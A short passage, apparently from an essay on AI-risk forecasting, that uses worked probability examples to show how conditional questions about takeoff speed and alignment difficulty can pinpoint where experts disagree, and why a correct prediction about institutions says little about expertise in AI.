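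Experts could make their opinions more useful by answering conditional questions. In the example, the person who gives a fast takeoff a 90% chance and the person who gives it 10% would both say that alignment has an 80% chance of being hard if takeoff is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow. They would learn that they agree about alignment and institutions and need to argue only about takeoff. If their conditional answers also differed, takeoff speed couldn't fully explain their disagreement.

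An expert's record on one question is also weaker evidence about the other than people might expect. Suppose governments and companies fail over the next few years, as a pessimist predicted. Someone who started with the 50% credence in a fast takeoff should then raise their credence that alignment is hard from 60% to 67%. The correct prediction is good evidence that the pessimist understands institutions, but only slight evidence that they understand AI.
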